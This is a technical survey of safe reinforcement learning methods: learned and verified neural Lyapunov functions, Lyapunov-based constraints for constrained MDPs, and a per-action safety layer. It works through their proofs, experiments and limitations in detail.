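A badly shaped V wastes safe territory. The level sets of a quadratic function are ellipsoids, and an ellipsoid that fits inside a long, curved region of attraction may cover little of it. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, let a neural network learn the shape. Their candidate is

V(x) = φ(x) · φ(x)

where φ is a network that outputs zero only at the target. They build this property into the network's weights, so V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else whatever training does to the parameters. Only the descent condition remains to be checked.

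The algorithm trains V as a classifier that separates safe states from unsafe ones. It samples states from a set slightly larger than the certified one and simulates the policy from each. If a trajectory ends in the certified set, its starting state is safe, because the policy will bring the system from any state in that set to the target. The loss penalises safe states outside a chosen level set and unsafe states inside it. It also penalises any rise in V from a safe state, with a weight of 1,000. After each update, the algorithm repeats the grid check to find the new certified set.

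On a simulated pendulum with a fixed linear controller, the certified set covered most of the true region of attraction after 18 rounds. It was larger than the sets certified by a quadratic function and by a sixth-degree polynomial, though the method for finding the polynomial was at a disadvantage because it could not account for the motor's torque limit. Richards and colleagues do not guarantee that the set grows, and an update can shrink it.

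Some of the simulated trajectories are unsafe, so this training needs a simulator or a learned model. Richards and colleagues suggest adding the training to the safe exploration loop, using the Gaussian process's predictions instead of the simulator. That would remove both of the 2002 requirements, but they tested the method only on the pendulum, using dynamics they could simulate.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, replaced the grid with a solver and trained the controller together with V. Their method alternates between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts the networks to reduce a loss on sampled states, which in its basic form is

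V(x*)² + average of max(0, −V(x)) + average of max(0, dV/dt)

The three terms penalise a nonzero value at the target x*, negative values elsewhere, and increases along trajectories. The falsifier then searches for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. If it finds one, the learner adds the state to its training data and retrains. If none exists, the procedure stops with a proven Lyapunov function.

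### What a solver proves

A loss of zero shows only that the sampled states satisfy the conditions. If the conditions fail on one part in 100,000 of the domain, a random sample of 10,000 states misses every violation about 90% of the time. V can increase along a trajectory that enters a region where the conditions fail, so the argument that the trajectory stays in a safe set no longer holds.

A solver works with boxes of states instead of single points. It computes a bound on V or dV/dt that holds everywhere in a box. If the bound rules out a violation, the solver discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and tries again. This procedure is called branch and bound. When no boxes remain, the conditions hold at every state in the domain, not only at the sampled ones.

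Like Perkins and Barto's proofs, this one assumes that the equations of motion are exact. It also guarantees convergence only from the largest level set that fits inside the domain. A trajectory that starts near the domain's edge can leave while V is still decreasing, and the proof establishes nothing about V outside the domain.

Solvers also skip a small neighbourhood of the target because V and its rate of change both approach zero there, so any numerical tolerance is eventually too coarse. The grid check fails there for much the same reason. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) exclude states within 10⁻⁶ of the target, and they report that three competing tools exclude radii from about 10⁻⁴ to about 0.1.

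### How large a system can be verified

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete when V is a ReLU network, a common type whose output is piecewise linear. A single bad state refutes a candidate, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case to prove that there are none.

Their own method uses the network's piecewise linear structure, which divides the domain into flat-sided regions with V linear in each. If V is positive at the corners of a region, it is positive throughout. The gradient of V is constant within the region, so only the dynamics make the descent check nonlinear. The program checks the regions in parallel and returns a counterexample from each one that fails, so the learner can receive several counterexamples per check instead of one. For one early candidate on a three-state system, it found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

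Violations are hardest to find when a candidate Lyapunov function is almost right. Late in training on a two-joint robot arm, only one region still contained a violation. Yarbrough and colleagues' method found it in 13 seconds, while one leading general-purpose verifier took 53 minutes and another had not found it after an hour.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, limit in advance how steep the network can be and use this limit to derive bounds on its second and third derivatives. With these bounds, evaluating the function and its derivatives at the centre of a box can cover a much larger box than the steepness limit alone would allow. Their systems are also subject to disturbances of limited size, which can keep the system from settling exactly at the target, so the guarantee is that it reaches a small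 region around the target and stays there.

These are the largest systems in the two papers:

| System | State variables | Controller | Verified by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 4 | learned with V | Wei and colleagues | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | learned with V | Wei and colleagues | 8 minutes |
| SCARA industrial arm | 8 | learned with V | Wei and colleagues | 9.5 hours |
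| Two-joint arm | 4 | neural network, trained beforehand | Yarbrough and colleagues | 53 minutes |
| Epidemic on a network | 10 | none | Yarbrough and colleagues | 77 seconds |

Wei and colleagues' times cover only the descent condition for their smallest networks, on a graphics processor, while Yarbrough and colleagues' times include training V. The number of state variables is a poor measure of difficulty across different kinds of system. The ten-variable epidemic model has simple equations and settles down without a controller, and its V needed only 107 regions, compared with 3,010 for the four-variable arm. The largest system with a learned controller verified here has eight state variables. Going from four to six variables multiplied Wei and colleagues' time by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by another 68.

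Training also gets harder as the dimension grows. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that the region of attraction then occupies a vanishing fraction of the domain, so random samples nearly always miss it. For example, a ball that just fits inside a hypercube fills 79% of it in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.25% in ten. The paper addresses this by using gradient descent to search for informative states and by gradually enlarging the training domain. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025), which extends verification to randomly disturbed systems, also names high dimension as a major obstacle to both generating training data and verification.

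On small systems, a learned V can certify a larger invariant set than a standard quadratic function, but it does not always do so. For a pendulum, Wei and colleagues certified a set covering 72 to 75% of the state space they considered, compared with 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues and 23% for the quadratic function. On a vehicle-steering task, the method of Chang and colleagues certified 44%, compared with 51% for the quadratic function.

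In all of this work, the networks learn from equations or simulations, and the proof comes after training. This suits a designer who wants a controller that is safe from its first use. An agent that keeps learning on the real system would need a new proof after each change to its policy, and for the SCARA arm each proof would take more than nine hours.

### Learning from samples without a model

An agent without a model cannot check the descent condition at states it has not visited. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, a 2020 paper by Han, Zhang and colleagues, therefore replaces the condition at every state with one average. Let r(x) be the squared distance from the target, up to some maximum R. For positive constants α₁, α₂ and α₃, the requirements are

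α₁ r(x) ≤ V(x) ≤ α₂ r(x)

E[ V(x′) − V(x) + α₃ r(x) ] ≤ 0

where x′ is the state after x and the expectation runs over the states that the policy visits in the long run. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, restate the result: the expected squared distance from the target tends to zero. They assume that the system settles into a single long-run distribution of states, and that learning can start from any state in a neighbourhood of the target.

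The average condition is weaker evidence than it appears because it nearly restates the theorem's conclusion. Once the system reaches its long-run distribution, x′ has the same distribution as x, so V(x′) − V(x) averages to zero for any V. The inequality then reduces to α₃ E[r(x)] ≤ 0, which holds only if the system spends all its time at the target. The theorem is true, but its proof does not depend on V, so any practical benefit of V must come from guiding the policy during training.

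The 2020 algorithm, the Lyapunov actor-critic, uses as V a value function learned from a cost that is zero only at the target. It adds the inequality to the policy's training objective with a Lagrange multiplier, so like other Lagrangian methods it allows violations early in training. Its tests used simulated robot tasks and a model of a gene network. A related paper from the same year relaxed the goal from convergence to ultimate boundedness, meaning that the system eventually enters a limited region around the target and stays there. This goal is more realistic for a system under constant disturbance, and Wei and colleagues later used a solver to verify this property.

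Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate Lyapunov function alongside the value function. Earlier methods of this kind could use only data from the current policy, which is wasteful because the policy keeps changing. Gill and Constantiescu make V depend on the action as well as the state and estimate its rate of change as

D = [ V(x′, π(x′)) − V(x, a) ] / Δt

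The action a may come from an old policy, but the next action π(x′) comes from the current one, so old data remain usable. The loss for V is

average of max(0, −V(x, a)) + average of max(0, D + m) + V(x*, π(x*))²

where m > 0 is a minimum rate of decrease. The policy's own loss gains a penalty proportional to max(0, D + m). Nothing restricts which actions the agent tries, so this method does not make exploration safe.

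They added the penalty to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored data, and compared the result with four other algorithms on a pendulum. Over ten runs of 100,000 steps each, it achieved the highest reward and converged in the fewest steps. In simulated trajectories, its V still violated the descent condition, but less often than the functions learned by the Lyapunov actor-critic and by an earlier method limited to current data. Gill and Constantiescu propose to certify stability when the loss, without the margin m, reaches zero. On sampled data, this leaves the states between samples unchecked, the same gap as before. They also report better performance on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables, more than any system in the table above, but no solver has verified the function learned for it.

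### How many samples would be enough

Han and colleagues (the 2026 paper) try to turn the average condition into a guarantee from finite data. They run M independent trajectories of T steps each and compute the average of V(x′) − V(x) + α₃r(x) over all of them. Suppose that this average is at most −ε and that

T ≥ (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−κ))

Then, according to their theorem, the system is stable with probability at least

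1 − exp( −2M [ (ε − 2b₁T^(κ−1)) / b₂ ]² )

Here b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)R and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)R, and κ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the system approaches its long-run distribution.

Their algorithm, L-REINFORCE, modifies REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE is the special case in which V = r and α₃ = 1. They tested both on a simulated cart with a pole, where the agent could push left, push right or do nothing. L-REINFORCE brought the cart to the centre with the pole upright from several starting positions. With REINFORCE, the cart did not settle at the centre and the pole kept swinging. The agent could let the pole fall during training, and the episode ended when the tilt exceeded 0.35 radians (20 degrees).

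The theorem does not support a stability guarantee for this experiment, which used M = 20 trajectories of T = 250 steps, with ε = 0.0001, R = 1,000 and α₃ = 0.005. The way V is constructed makes α₂ at least 0.01, so the condition on T requires at least 150,000 steps per trajectory. Even if the 20 trajectories were infinitely long, the theorem would guarantee stability with a probability of less than one in a billion. A 95% guarantee would require about 94 billion trajectories.

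More data would not help either, because the theorem's two conditions contradict each other. Along a trajectory, the changes in V add up to the last value minus the first. V stays between 0 and α₂R, so its average fall per step is at most α₂R/T. The sample average can therefore reach −ε only if T is at most α₂R/ε. But the other condition requires T to be at least b₁/ε, which is larger because b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)R. If α₂ = 0.01 in the experiment, T would have to be at most 100,000 and at least 150,000. Other values of the constants lead to the same conflict. The case for L-REINFORCE therefore rests on the cart simulation.

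A learned V can also constrain actions directly. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) describes a companion method in which a policy adds small corrections to the torques of a conventional robot controller. At every control step, a projection changes the correction if the learned V would not otherwise decrease. On robot arms with many joints, the projection was active about 70% of the time, so it often overrode the policy. The projection applies during training as well as afterwards, but it brings the arm to its target only if the learned V is a valid Lyapunov function.

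## Turning a limit on total cost into a constraint at every state

The Lyapunov functions discussed so far help prove that a system reaches its target or stays near it. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) uses one to bound accumulated cost instead. In a CMDP, the single limit d₀ on the expected total constraint cost is awkward for learning algorithms because whether the agent can take a risk in one state without exceeding the limit depends on the risks it takes in others. Dynamic programming, however, improves a policy one state at a time.

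Chow and colleagues split the limit into a separate constraint for each state. Their theory covers any system with finitely many states and actions, whereas most of the earlier work discussed in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* assumes that the action enters the dynamics linearly.

### The inequality and its proof

Suppose that every run ends in a terminal state, where costs stop, and that there is no discounting. Suppose also that the designer has a baseline policy π_B that respects the limit. A Lyapunov function is now any function L that is never negative, equals zero in the terminal state and satisfies

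L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[ L(x′) | x, π_B ]  in every other state x

L(x₀) ≤ d₀

L(x) works like an allowance for constraint cost over the rest of the run. It has to cover the constraint cost in the current state plus the expected allowance in the next one. The baseline's own expected remaining constraint cost, D_B(x), always qualifies because it satisfies the first line with equality. So the designer doesn't have to search for a Lyapunov function, the main difficulty with Perkins and Barto's method, but must supply a baseline policy that respects the limit.

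Now take any other policy π that satisfies the same inequality in every state:

d(x) + E[ L(x′) | x, π ] ≤ L(x)

This policy also respects the limit.

*Proof.* In the starting state, the inequality gives L(x₀) ≥ d(x₀) + E[L(x₁)]. It also holds in whatever state x₁ turns out to be, so E[L(x₁)] ≥ E[d(x₁)] + E[L(x₂)]. Repeating this for n steps gives

L(x₀) ≥ E[ d(x₀) + d(x₁) + … + d(xₙ₋₁) ] + E[ L(xₙ) ]

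The last term is never negative, so the expected constraint cost over any number of steps is at most L(x₀), which is at most d₀.

The inequality requires L to fall at each step, on average, by at least the constraint cost just incurred. Perkins and Barto had proposed similar descent conditions, but this one doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches a goal, because L may stay level wherever the constraint cost is zero. Chow and colleagues instead assume that every run ends.

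Because the inequality limits only an average, the agent may take an action that raises L if it does so rarely enough. The inequality therefore restricts the probabilities of actions, whereas Perkins and Barto restricted the actions themselves. The guarantee likewise applies to the expected total cost, not to the cost of each run.

An appendix to the paper adapts the method to limit the probability of ever entering a hazardous region. The designer adds a marker to the state that records whether the agent has already entered the region, and assigns a constraint cost of 1 to the first entry only. The total for each run is 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of entering.

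### Sharing out the unused part of the limit

If L is the baseline's constraint cost, the new policy has very little freedom. Suppose the limit is 5 and the baseline uses 2. The agent still cannot raise the expected remaining cost in any state, even though 3 units are unused. If the baseline has the lowest possible constraint cost, which the paper suggests as one starting point, the agent can only switch between equally safe actions.

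Chow and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary cost ε(x) ≥ 0 to every step:

L(x) = E[ Σₜ ( d(xₜ) + ε(xₜ) ) | x₀ = x, π_B ]

*Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) describes this L as the baseline's value function for constraint cost with an additional cost per step. Since L(x) equals d(x) + ε(x) plus the expected next L under the baseline, the inequality for a new policy simplifies to

E[ L(x′) | x, π ] − E[ L(x′) | x, π_B ] ≤ ε(x)

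In state x, the new policy may raise the expected next value of L by at most ε(x) compared with the baseline. The requirement L(x₀) ≤ d₀ becomes a budget for the auxiliary cost:

Σₓ N(x) ε(x) ≤ d₀ − D_B(x₀)

where N(x) is the expected number of visits to x in a run of the baseline, and the right-hand side is the unused part of the limit.

Many choices of ε fit this budget. Chow and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum of ε(x) over all states, hoping that a larger set of permitted policies is more likely to include the best one. Both the sum and the budget constraint are linear in ε, so this is a linear program. Raising ε(x) by 1 adds 1 to the sum whatever the state, but uses N(x) of the budget, so the solution puts the whole budget on the state that the baseline visits least.

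Suppose the unused limit is 3 and the baseline reaches a particular state once in 1,000 runs. The linear program may then set ε = 3,000 in that state and zero everywhere else. The agent can do almost anything in that state, but elsewhere it may not raise the expected next L. It also can't easily visit the state more often, because L is at least 3,000 there and moving towards it raises the expected next L. If the baseline never reaches some state, the linear program has no finite solution. These problems arise because the objective gives ε the same weight in rarely visited states as in frequently visited ones.

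A second solution avoids this by requiring ε to be the same in every state. The largest constant that fits the budget is

ε = ( d₀ − D_B(x₀) ) / E[ T | x₀, π_B ]

where T is the length of a run. With a limit of 5, a baseline cost of 2 and an average length of 60 steps, ε is 3/60 = 0.05 per step. If the average length is hard to compute, the designer can use the maximum length instead. With a maximum of 200 steps, this gives 0.015, which is safe but more restrictive. In the discounted version of the theory, which Chow and colleagues set out in 2019, the constant is (1 − γ)(d₀ − D_B(x₀)), or 0.03 when γ = 0.99.

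With ε = 0.05, L(x) is the baseline's expected remaining constraint cost plus 0.05 for each remaining step. Suppose the baseline goes around an obstacle, and a shortcut across it would add 1 to the constraint cost but save ten steps. The state-action Lyapunov value is the value of L when the agent takes a particular action first and then follows the baseline. The shortcut raises this value by 1 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p and otherwise follows the baseline, the average rise is 0.5p. This must not exceed 0.05, so p can be at most 0.1.

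Under this rule, even harmless detours use up some of the agent's allowance of 0.05 per step. Ten extra steps on clear ground also raise L by 0.5, because L includes in advance the allowance the agent could use at each of them. The agent can therefore take such a detour with probability at most 0.1.

### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration begins with a policy that respects the limit and repeats four steps:

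1. Compute ε and L, using the current policy as the baseline.
2. Compute the current policy's expected task cost V(x) from every state.
3. In each state, find the action probabilities that minimise the expected value of c(x, a) + V(x′) while satisfying the inequality for L.
4. Make the result the new current policy.

By the proof above, every policy in the sequence respects the limit. The expected task cost from any state also never rises from one policy to the next. This is because the current policy satisfies its own inequality when ε is nonnegative, so step 3 can always keep the current action probabilities if no others are better. Both properties hold for any nonnegative ε that fits the budget, including the constant one. To prove that the policies themselves converge, Chow and colleagues add regularisation terms that give both optimisation problems a unique solution.

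Safe value iteration replaces the full policy evaluation in step 2 with a one-step update to its estimate of the task cost, then rebuilds L for the new policy. Chow and colleagues prove that its policies stay within the limit and that the procedure converges, but they don't prove that each policy is at least as good as the one before.

Step 3 requires solving a small linear program at every state, with one variable per action. On a 60-by-60 grid, one pass over all the states took about 25 seconds, so safe policy iteration took roughly 1,500 seconds (60 passes) and safe value iteration roughly 5,000 seconds (about 200 passes). The standard linear program for the whole CMDP took more than 9,500 seconds but found the exact optimum.

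Safe policy iteration can stop short of the optimum. Suppose each run passes two junctions, and each junction has a shortcut that crosses one obstacle. The first shortcut saves 2 steps, the second saves 10, and the limit is an average of 1 obstacle per run. The best policy always takes the second shortcut and never the first. The baseline takes neither, and its runs last 50 steps. With a constant ε, the algorithm gives the two junctions nearly equal slack in every round, so it ends up taking each shortcut about half the time. This saves about 6 steps on average instead of 10. By then the policy has reached the limit and ε is practically zero. Taking the second shortcut more often would raise L at that junction, which the inequality forbids, and taking the first less often would only make the runs longer.

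### What optimality would require

Chow and colleagues do have a theorem about reaching the optimum, but it needs what they call Assumption 1, that the baseline is already close to an optimal policy π*. They measure the distance in each state by the total variation D_TV(x), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. Let T̄ be the maximum length of a run and D_max the largest constraint cost per step. The theorem uses the auxiliary cost

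ε*(x) = 2 T̄ D_max D_TV(x)

which is large enough for the permitted set to include π*, provided that the budget can accommodate it. Dynamic programming restricted to this set then finds an optimal policy. To make ε* fit the budget, Assumption 1 requires, among other things, that in every state

D_TV(x) ≤ ( d₀ − D_B(x₀) ) / ( 2 T̄² D_max )

For the example with 3 units unused, a maximum length of 200 and D_max = 1, the bound is 3/80,000, or 0.0000375. If the optimal policy always turns left in some state, the baseline must turn left there at least 99.996% of the time, so the baseline has to be practically optimal already.

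The designer can't check the assumption without knowing π*, which the paper acknowledges is a difficulty. It defends the iterative algorithms by arguing that repeated improvement may bring the baseline close enough for the theorem to apply. This gives little assurance because the bound is so tight, and the two-junction example shows that the process can stall far from the optimum. The theorem's value is mainly conceptual. Chow and colleagues describe it as the first result to connect optimality in CMDPs with Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming.

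### The deep versions

Both algorithms require the transition probabilities P and stored values for every state. Chow and colleagues also developed two versions that use neural networks and learn from recorded transitions. Safe DQN (SDQN) adapts deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each action, and safe DPI (SDPI) adapts approximate policy iteration.

Each version trains three networks. For every state and action, they estimate the future task cost Q, the future constraint cost Q_D and the number of remaining steps Q_T. Apart from a term that is the same for every action, the state-action Lyapunov value with a constant ε is

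Q_L(x, a) = Q_D(x, a) + ε Q_T(x, a)

The same networks estimate the baseline cost and run length that determine ε, so these versions need neither P nor the linear program that produces the odd solution. Each algorithm computes the best permitted action probabilities for a batch of recorded states, then trains a policy network to reproduce them, a step called policy distillation. SDPI evaluates the current policy before improving it, whereas SDQN trains its task-cost network on the values of the newly optimised actions. SDPI can also mix the old and new policies to make smaller changes.

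To avoid solving a linear program for every sampled state, one can add a small reward for randomness with weight τ. The best permitted probabilities then have the form

π(a | x) ∝ exp( −[ Q(x, a) + λ(x) Q_L(x, a) ] / τ )

Here λ(x) plays the same role as the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, but each state has its own multiplier, and the algorithm solves for it directly instead of raising it after violations.

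The proof of safety no longer applies, because each approximation can break the inequality. Suppose the limit is 5 and the baseline's constraint cost is 2, but the network estimates it as 1. The algorithm then treats 4 units as unused instead of 3, and the next policy's expected cost can reach 6. Small errors in distillation also accumulate. If the policy network exceeds the permitted rise in L by 0.01 in every state, a run of 60 steps can add 0.6 to the expected total. The algorithm enforces the inequality only in the sampled states and relies on the network to generalise to the rest.

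### The grid-world tests

Chow and colleagues tested all four algorithms on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent starts in a corner and must reach a goal on the opposite side within 200 moves. Each move has a cost of 1, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1,000. With probability 0.05, the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of its chosen one. It can pass through obstacles, but each visit has a constraint cost of 1. In the standard setting, obstacles cover 30% of the cells and the limit is 5. The published results are averages over 20 trials.

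In the planning tests, the algorithms had access to the dynamics, and obstacle density ranged from 0 to 50%. They started from the policy with the lowest constraint cost. The comparison included the Lagrangian method, the exact linear program, and two simpler ways of replacing the limit on total cost with a stricter constraint. Both simpler methods were tested with policy iteration and with value iteration.

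One of these surrogates divides the limit equally among the steps. With a limit of 5 and 200 steps, the chance of moving onto an obstacle may not exceed 2.5% at any step. If random moves are equally likely in all four directions, they alone create a 3.75% chance in a cell with obstacles on three sides, so no action there satisfies the constraint. The Lyapunov inequality avoids this problem because it limits only the increase over the baseline, which is subject to the same random moves. The other surrogate fixes its set of permitted policies before it considers the task cost.

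The policies from both surrogates stayed within the limit but hardly improved on the initial policy. Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration both stayed within the limit at every density. Safe policy iteration also performed well throughout. Safe value iteration was near-optimal when obstacles were sparse, but its performance declined as the density rose, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. The decline is consistent with their proofs, which guarantee that safe value iteration stays within the limit but not that it keeps improving. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal in most settings but began to exceed the limit at higher densities.

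In the learning tests the agent didn't know the dynamics. It observed either its position or an image of the whole grid, with a limit of either 1 or 5, for four variants in total. SDQN and SDPI earned good returns in all of them, in some cases close to those of the unconstrained algorithms. The Lagrangian method often earned less and was more likely to exceed the limit during training, even though Chow and colleagues had chosen its multiplier by an extensive search. With position input and a limit of 5, it failed to stay safe throughout training. Learning the multiplier instead led to similar or worse behaviour.

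Chow and colleagues started these agents from random policies to make the task harder. The theory requires a starting policy that respects the limit, so the tests don't show safety from the first episode. In the tests, once SDQN or SDPI had found a safe policy, its later policies stayed safe.

### Objections from reviewers and later researchers

The three reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper were favourable but questioned its assumptions. One reviewer objected that nobody can verify how close the baseline is to the optimum, and doubted that repeated linear programs would scale beyond small grids. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer still supported acceptance but remained "torn by the strong assumptions needed". The same reviewer also concluded, apparently from a misreading, that even the deep versions need a known model of the dynamics. The definition of the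 Lyapunov value contains the transition probabilities P, but SDQN and SDPI estimate the value with networks trained on observed transitions. The pseudocode was missing a cross-reference at this point, which may have caused the confusion.

Another reviewer asked why the paper did not compare its algorithms with methods that guarantee that each new policy is at least as good as the last. After reading the authors' response, the reviewer accepted that the approaches differ. Such a method could be applied to the sum of the task cost and the constraint cost, but that sum can fall while the constraint cost rises, so the guarantee doesn't enforce a separate limit on the constraint cost.

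This reviewer's more serious objection was to the assumption that every run ends within a fixed number of steps, whatever the policy. Under this assumption, the agent can never return to a state, because a policy that allowed one return would have some chance of any number of them. In the grid-world the agent can step back and forth, so the experiments don't appear to meet the assumption. A time limit of 200 moves would meet it only if the state also included the time, which would turn 625 states into as many as 125,000. The basic safety proof still holds, since it relies only on L never being negative. The fixed bound matters for Assumption 1 and the optimality theorem, but the theory doesn't require it when costs are discounted.

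The requirement for a safe starting policy is harder to avoid. Mhamed and Gu (2023) object in *SCPO* that such a policy can be difficult to create, so the method needs a second optimiser to produce one. A designer who knows the dynamics can compute the policy with the lowest constraint cost by dynamic programming, but if the dynamics are unknown, the agent may have to learn that policy by visiting the obstacles it is supposed to avoid.

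*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) develops an alternative that needs no auxiliary cost. In each state, the method estimates the constraint cost the agent has incurred so far and requires that this plus the expected future cost stay within d₀. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) presents the method as a way to avoid the heavy computation of earlier approaches, including the Lyapunov one. Satija and colleagues criticise the Lyapunov method for solving a linear program at every iteration, and for losing its theoretical guarantees when a heuristic replaces the program. The second criticism is too strong if the heuristic is the constant ε, because the proofs of safety and improvement still hold as long as the values are exact.

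They also point out that their theory requires only successive policies to be close, whereas Chow and colleagues need a baseline close to an unknown optimum. Their bound on the distance between successive policies has the same form as the one in Assumption 1, and a designer can enforce it. However, they need the bound to prove safety, while Chow and colleagues need theirs only for optimality. With the numbers above, each update could shift at most 0.0000375 of the probability in any state, so switching completely from one action to another would take more than 26,000 updates.

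Satija and colleagues compared the two methods on a 12-by-12 grid where the limit allowed two visits to pits. Over 20 runs, their method stayed within the limit more reliably than the Lyapunov method but earned a somewhat lower return. Both started from random policies and exceeded the limit early in training, so this comparison also did not test the case that the Lyapunov proof covers, in which learning begins with a safe baseline.

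## Correcting one action at a time: the safety layer

The temperature in a data centre must stay below a threshold at every moment, and a limit on an expected total cannot ensure this. The operator needs a check on each action before the cooling system carries it out. If the agent had only a few possible actions, a classifier trained on past data could rule out the dangerous ones, but valve settings and fan speeds vary continuously. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) adds a final layer to the policy network that moves an unsafe action to the closest one that a learned model predicts will be safe.

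### Forecasting the next reading

The forecast concerns a safety signal, such as a temperature, a pressure or the closeness of an obstacle. Let c(x) be its value in state x (earlier sections used c for the task cost), and let C be the largest value allowed. The aim is to keep c(x) ≤ C in every state the system visits, both during and after learning.

Dalal and colleagues do not model the whole system. They model only how an action changes the signal over one time step:

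c(x′) ≈ c(x) + g(x) · a

Each entry of the vector g(x) measures how sensitive the signal is to one component of the action. A small neural network computes g from the state, so the forecast can depend on the state in a complicated way but is always linear in the action.

The network learns g before reinforcement learning begins. For each task, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions, each lasting until a time limit or a constraint violation. They then fitted g by minimising the forecast's squared error. One hidden layer of ten units was enough for every task. Because the fit uses only single transitions, the data can come from any source, including human operators whose policy has no explicit formula.

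A more accurate forecast did not always make a safer layer. When each episode in the data repeated one random action, the regression error fell but the layer performed worse. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the variety of actions in the data matters more than the regression error.

### The closest permitted action

Let μ be the action the policy proposes. The layer solves a small quadratic program:

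minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

If μ satisfies the constraint, it is the solution. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies on the boundary, where c + g·a = C. To find it, introduce a multiplier λ and set the derivative of

½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c + g·a − C)

with respect to a to zero. This gives a − μ + λg = 0, or a = μ − λg. Substituting into the boundary equation gives c + g·μ − λ(g·g) = C, which determines λ. The solution that covers both cases is

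a* = μ − λg, with λ = max(0, (g·μ + c − C) / (g·g))

This is the first section's projection onto a single linear constraint, with h = C − c. The numerator is the amount by which the forecast exceeds the limit.

Suppose μ = (1, 0.5), g = (0.6, 0.8), c = 0.2 and C = 1. Then g·μ = 1, so the forecast is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. Since g·g = 1, λ = 0.2 and

a* = (1 − 0.12, 0.5 − 0.16) = (0.88, 0.34)

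The new forecast is 0.2 + 0.528 + 0.272 = 1, which is the limit. The second component changes more because the signal is more sensitive to it.

With several signals, Dalal and colleagues assume that at most one constraint is active at the solution. They compute λ for each constraint and apply only the correction with the largest λ. This rule is correct if all the vectors g have the same length, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the action is a single number, the policy proposes 1, and the constraints are a ≤ 0 and 0.1a ≤ 0.05. The first gives λ = 1 and the second gives λ = 5. The rule therefore applies the second correction and returns 0.5, which violates the first constraint. The published proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a constraint satisfied at a* is also satisfied at μ.

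Comparing the distances λ‖g‖ instead (1 and 0.5 here) fixes the problem. The problem probably didn't affect the experiments, where every signal measured the distance to a wall. But in a data centre that limits both temperature and pressure, the choice of units could determine which limit the layer enforces.

### The ball and spaceship tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a target, either along a line or inside a cube. The target jumps to a new random place every two seconds, and the agent sees only a noisy estimate of its position. In the other two, the agent controls the engines of a spaceship that must reach a fixed target, either along a corridor or inside a diamond-shaped arena. The agent earns more reward the closer the ball stays to its target, while in the spaceship tasks it earns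 1,000 points on arrival and nothing before. An episode ends immediately if the ball leaves its region or the nose of the spaceship touches a wall.

Dalal and colleagues used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose policy network outputs an action directly. They compared DDPG alone, DDPG with the safety layer, and DDPG with a penalty for coming too close to the boundary. They tried six margins for the penalty and kept the best one for each task. Each method had ten runs per task, with an evaluation episode after every training episode.

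With the safety layer, none of the evaluation episodes in any of the 40 runs ended in a violation, whereas a significant share did with the penalty at every margin tested. The best margin varied by task with no visible pattern.

The layer also led to the highest rewards and the fastest learning. In the spaceship tasks, it was the only method that learned a reasonable policy, and DDPG with the penalty did worse than plain DDPG. These tasks suit the layer because a spaceship that hits a wall loses its chance of reaching the target, so an agent that can wander safely will find the reward much sooner. On the easiest task, the ball on a line, plain DDPG also reached a reasonable score.

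The layer had some room for error because its limits were tighter than the real ones. It began correcting the ball 0.1 from the edge of a region one unit wide, and the spaceship 0.05 from the walls of a corridor of the same width. Only leaving the full region counted as a violation.

### When the forecast is wrong

The linear forecast works well for the ball, because the action is the ball's velocity and determines where it goes next. The spaceship has momentum, which the forecast ignores. With the engines off, a = 0, so the forecast predicts no change in the signal, however fast the ship is approaching the wall. A learned offset b(x) would correct this with almost no extra computation, since the closed form would only need c + b in place of c.

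Momentum causes another problem. A force applied for one step hardly changes the ship's position, so g is small and the correction can be very large. If the forecast exceeds the limit by 0.01 and g has length 0.001, the correction has size 10, but each engine's force must lie between −1 and 1. The quadratic program doesn't include the engines' limits, so the ship may be unable to carry out the corrected action. The safety margin has to compensate for both problems.

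Even a forecast of the right form can have the wrong coefficients. If the true sensitivity in the worked example were (0.7, 0.9), the corrected action would bring the signal to 1.12, 12% over the limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow for this error by adding a margin that grows with the model's uncertainty, but the safety layer uses its forecast as if it were exact.

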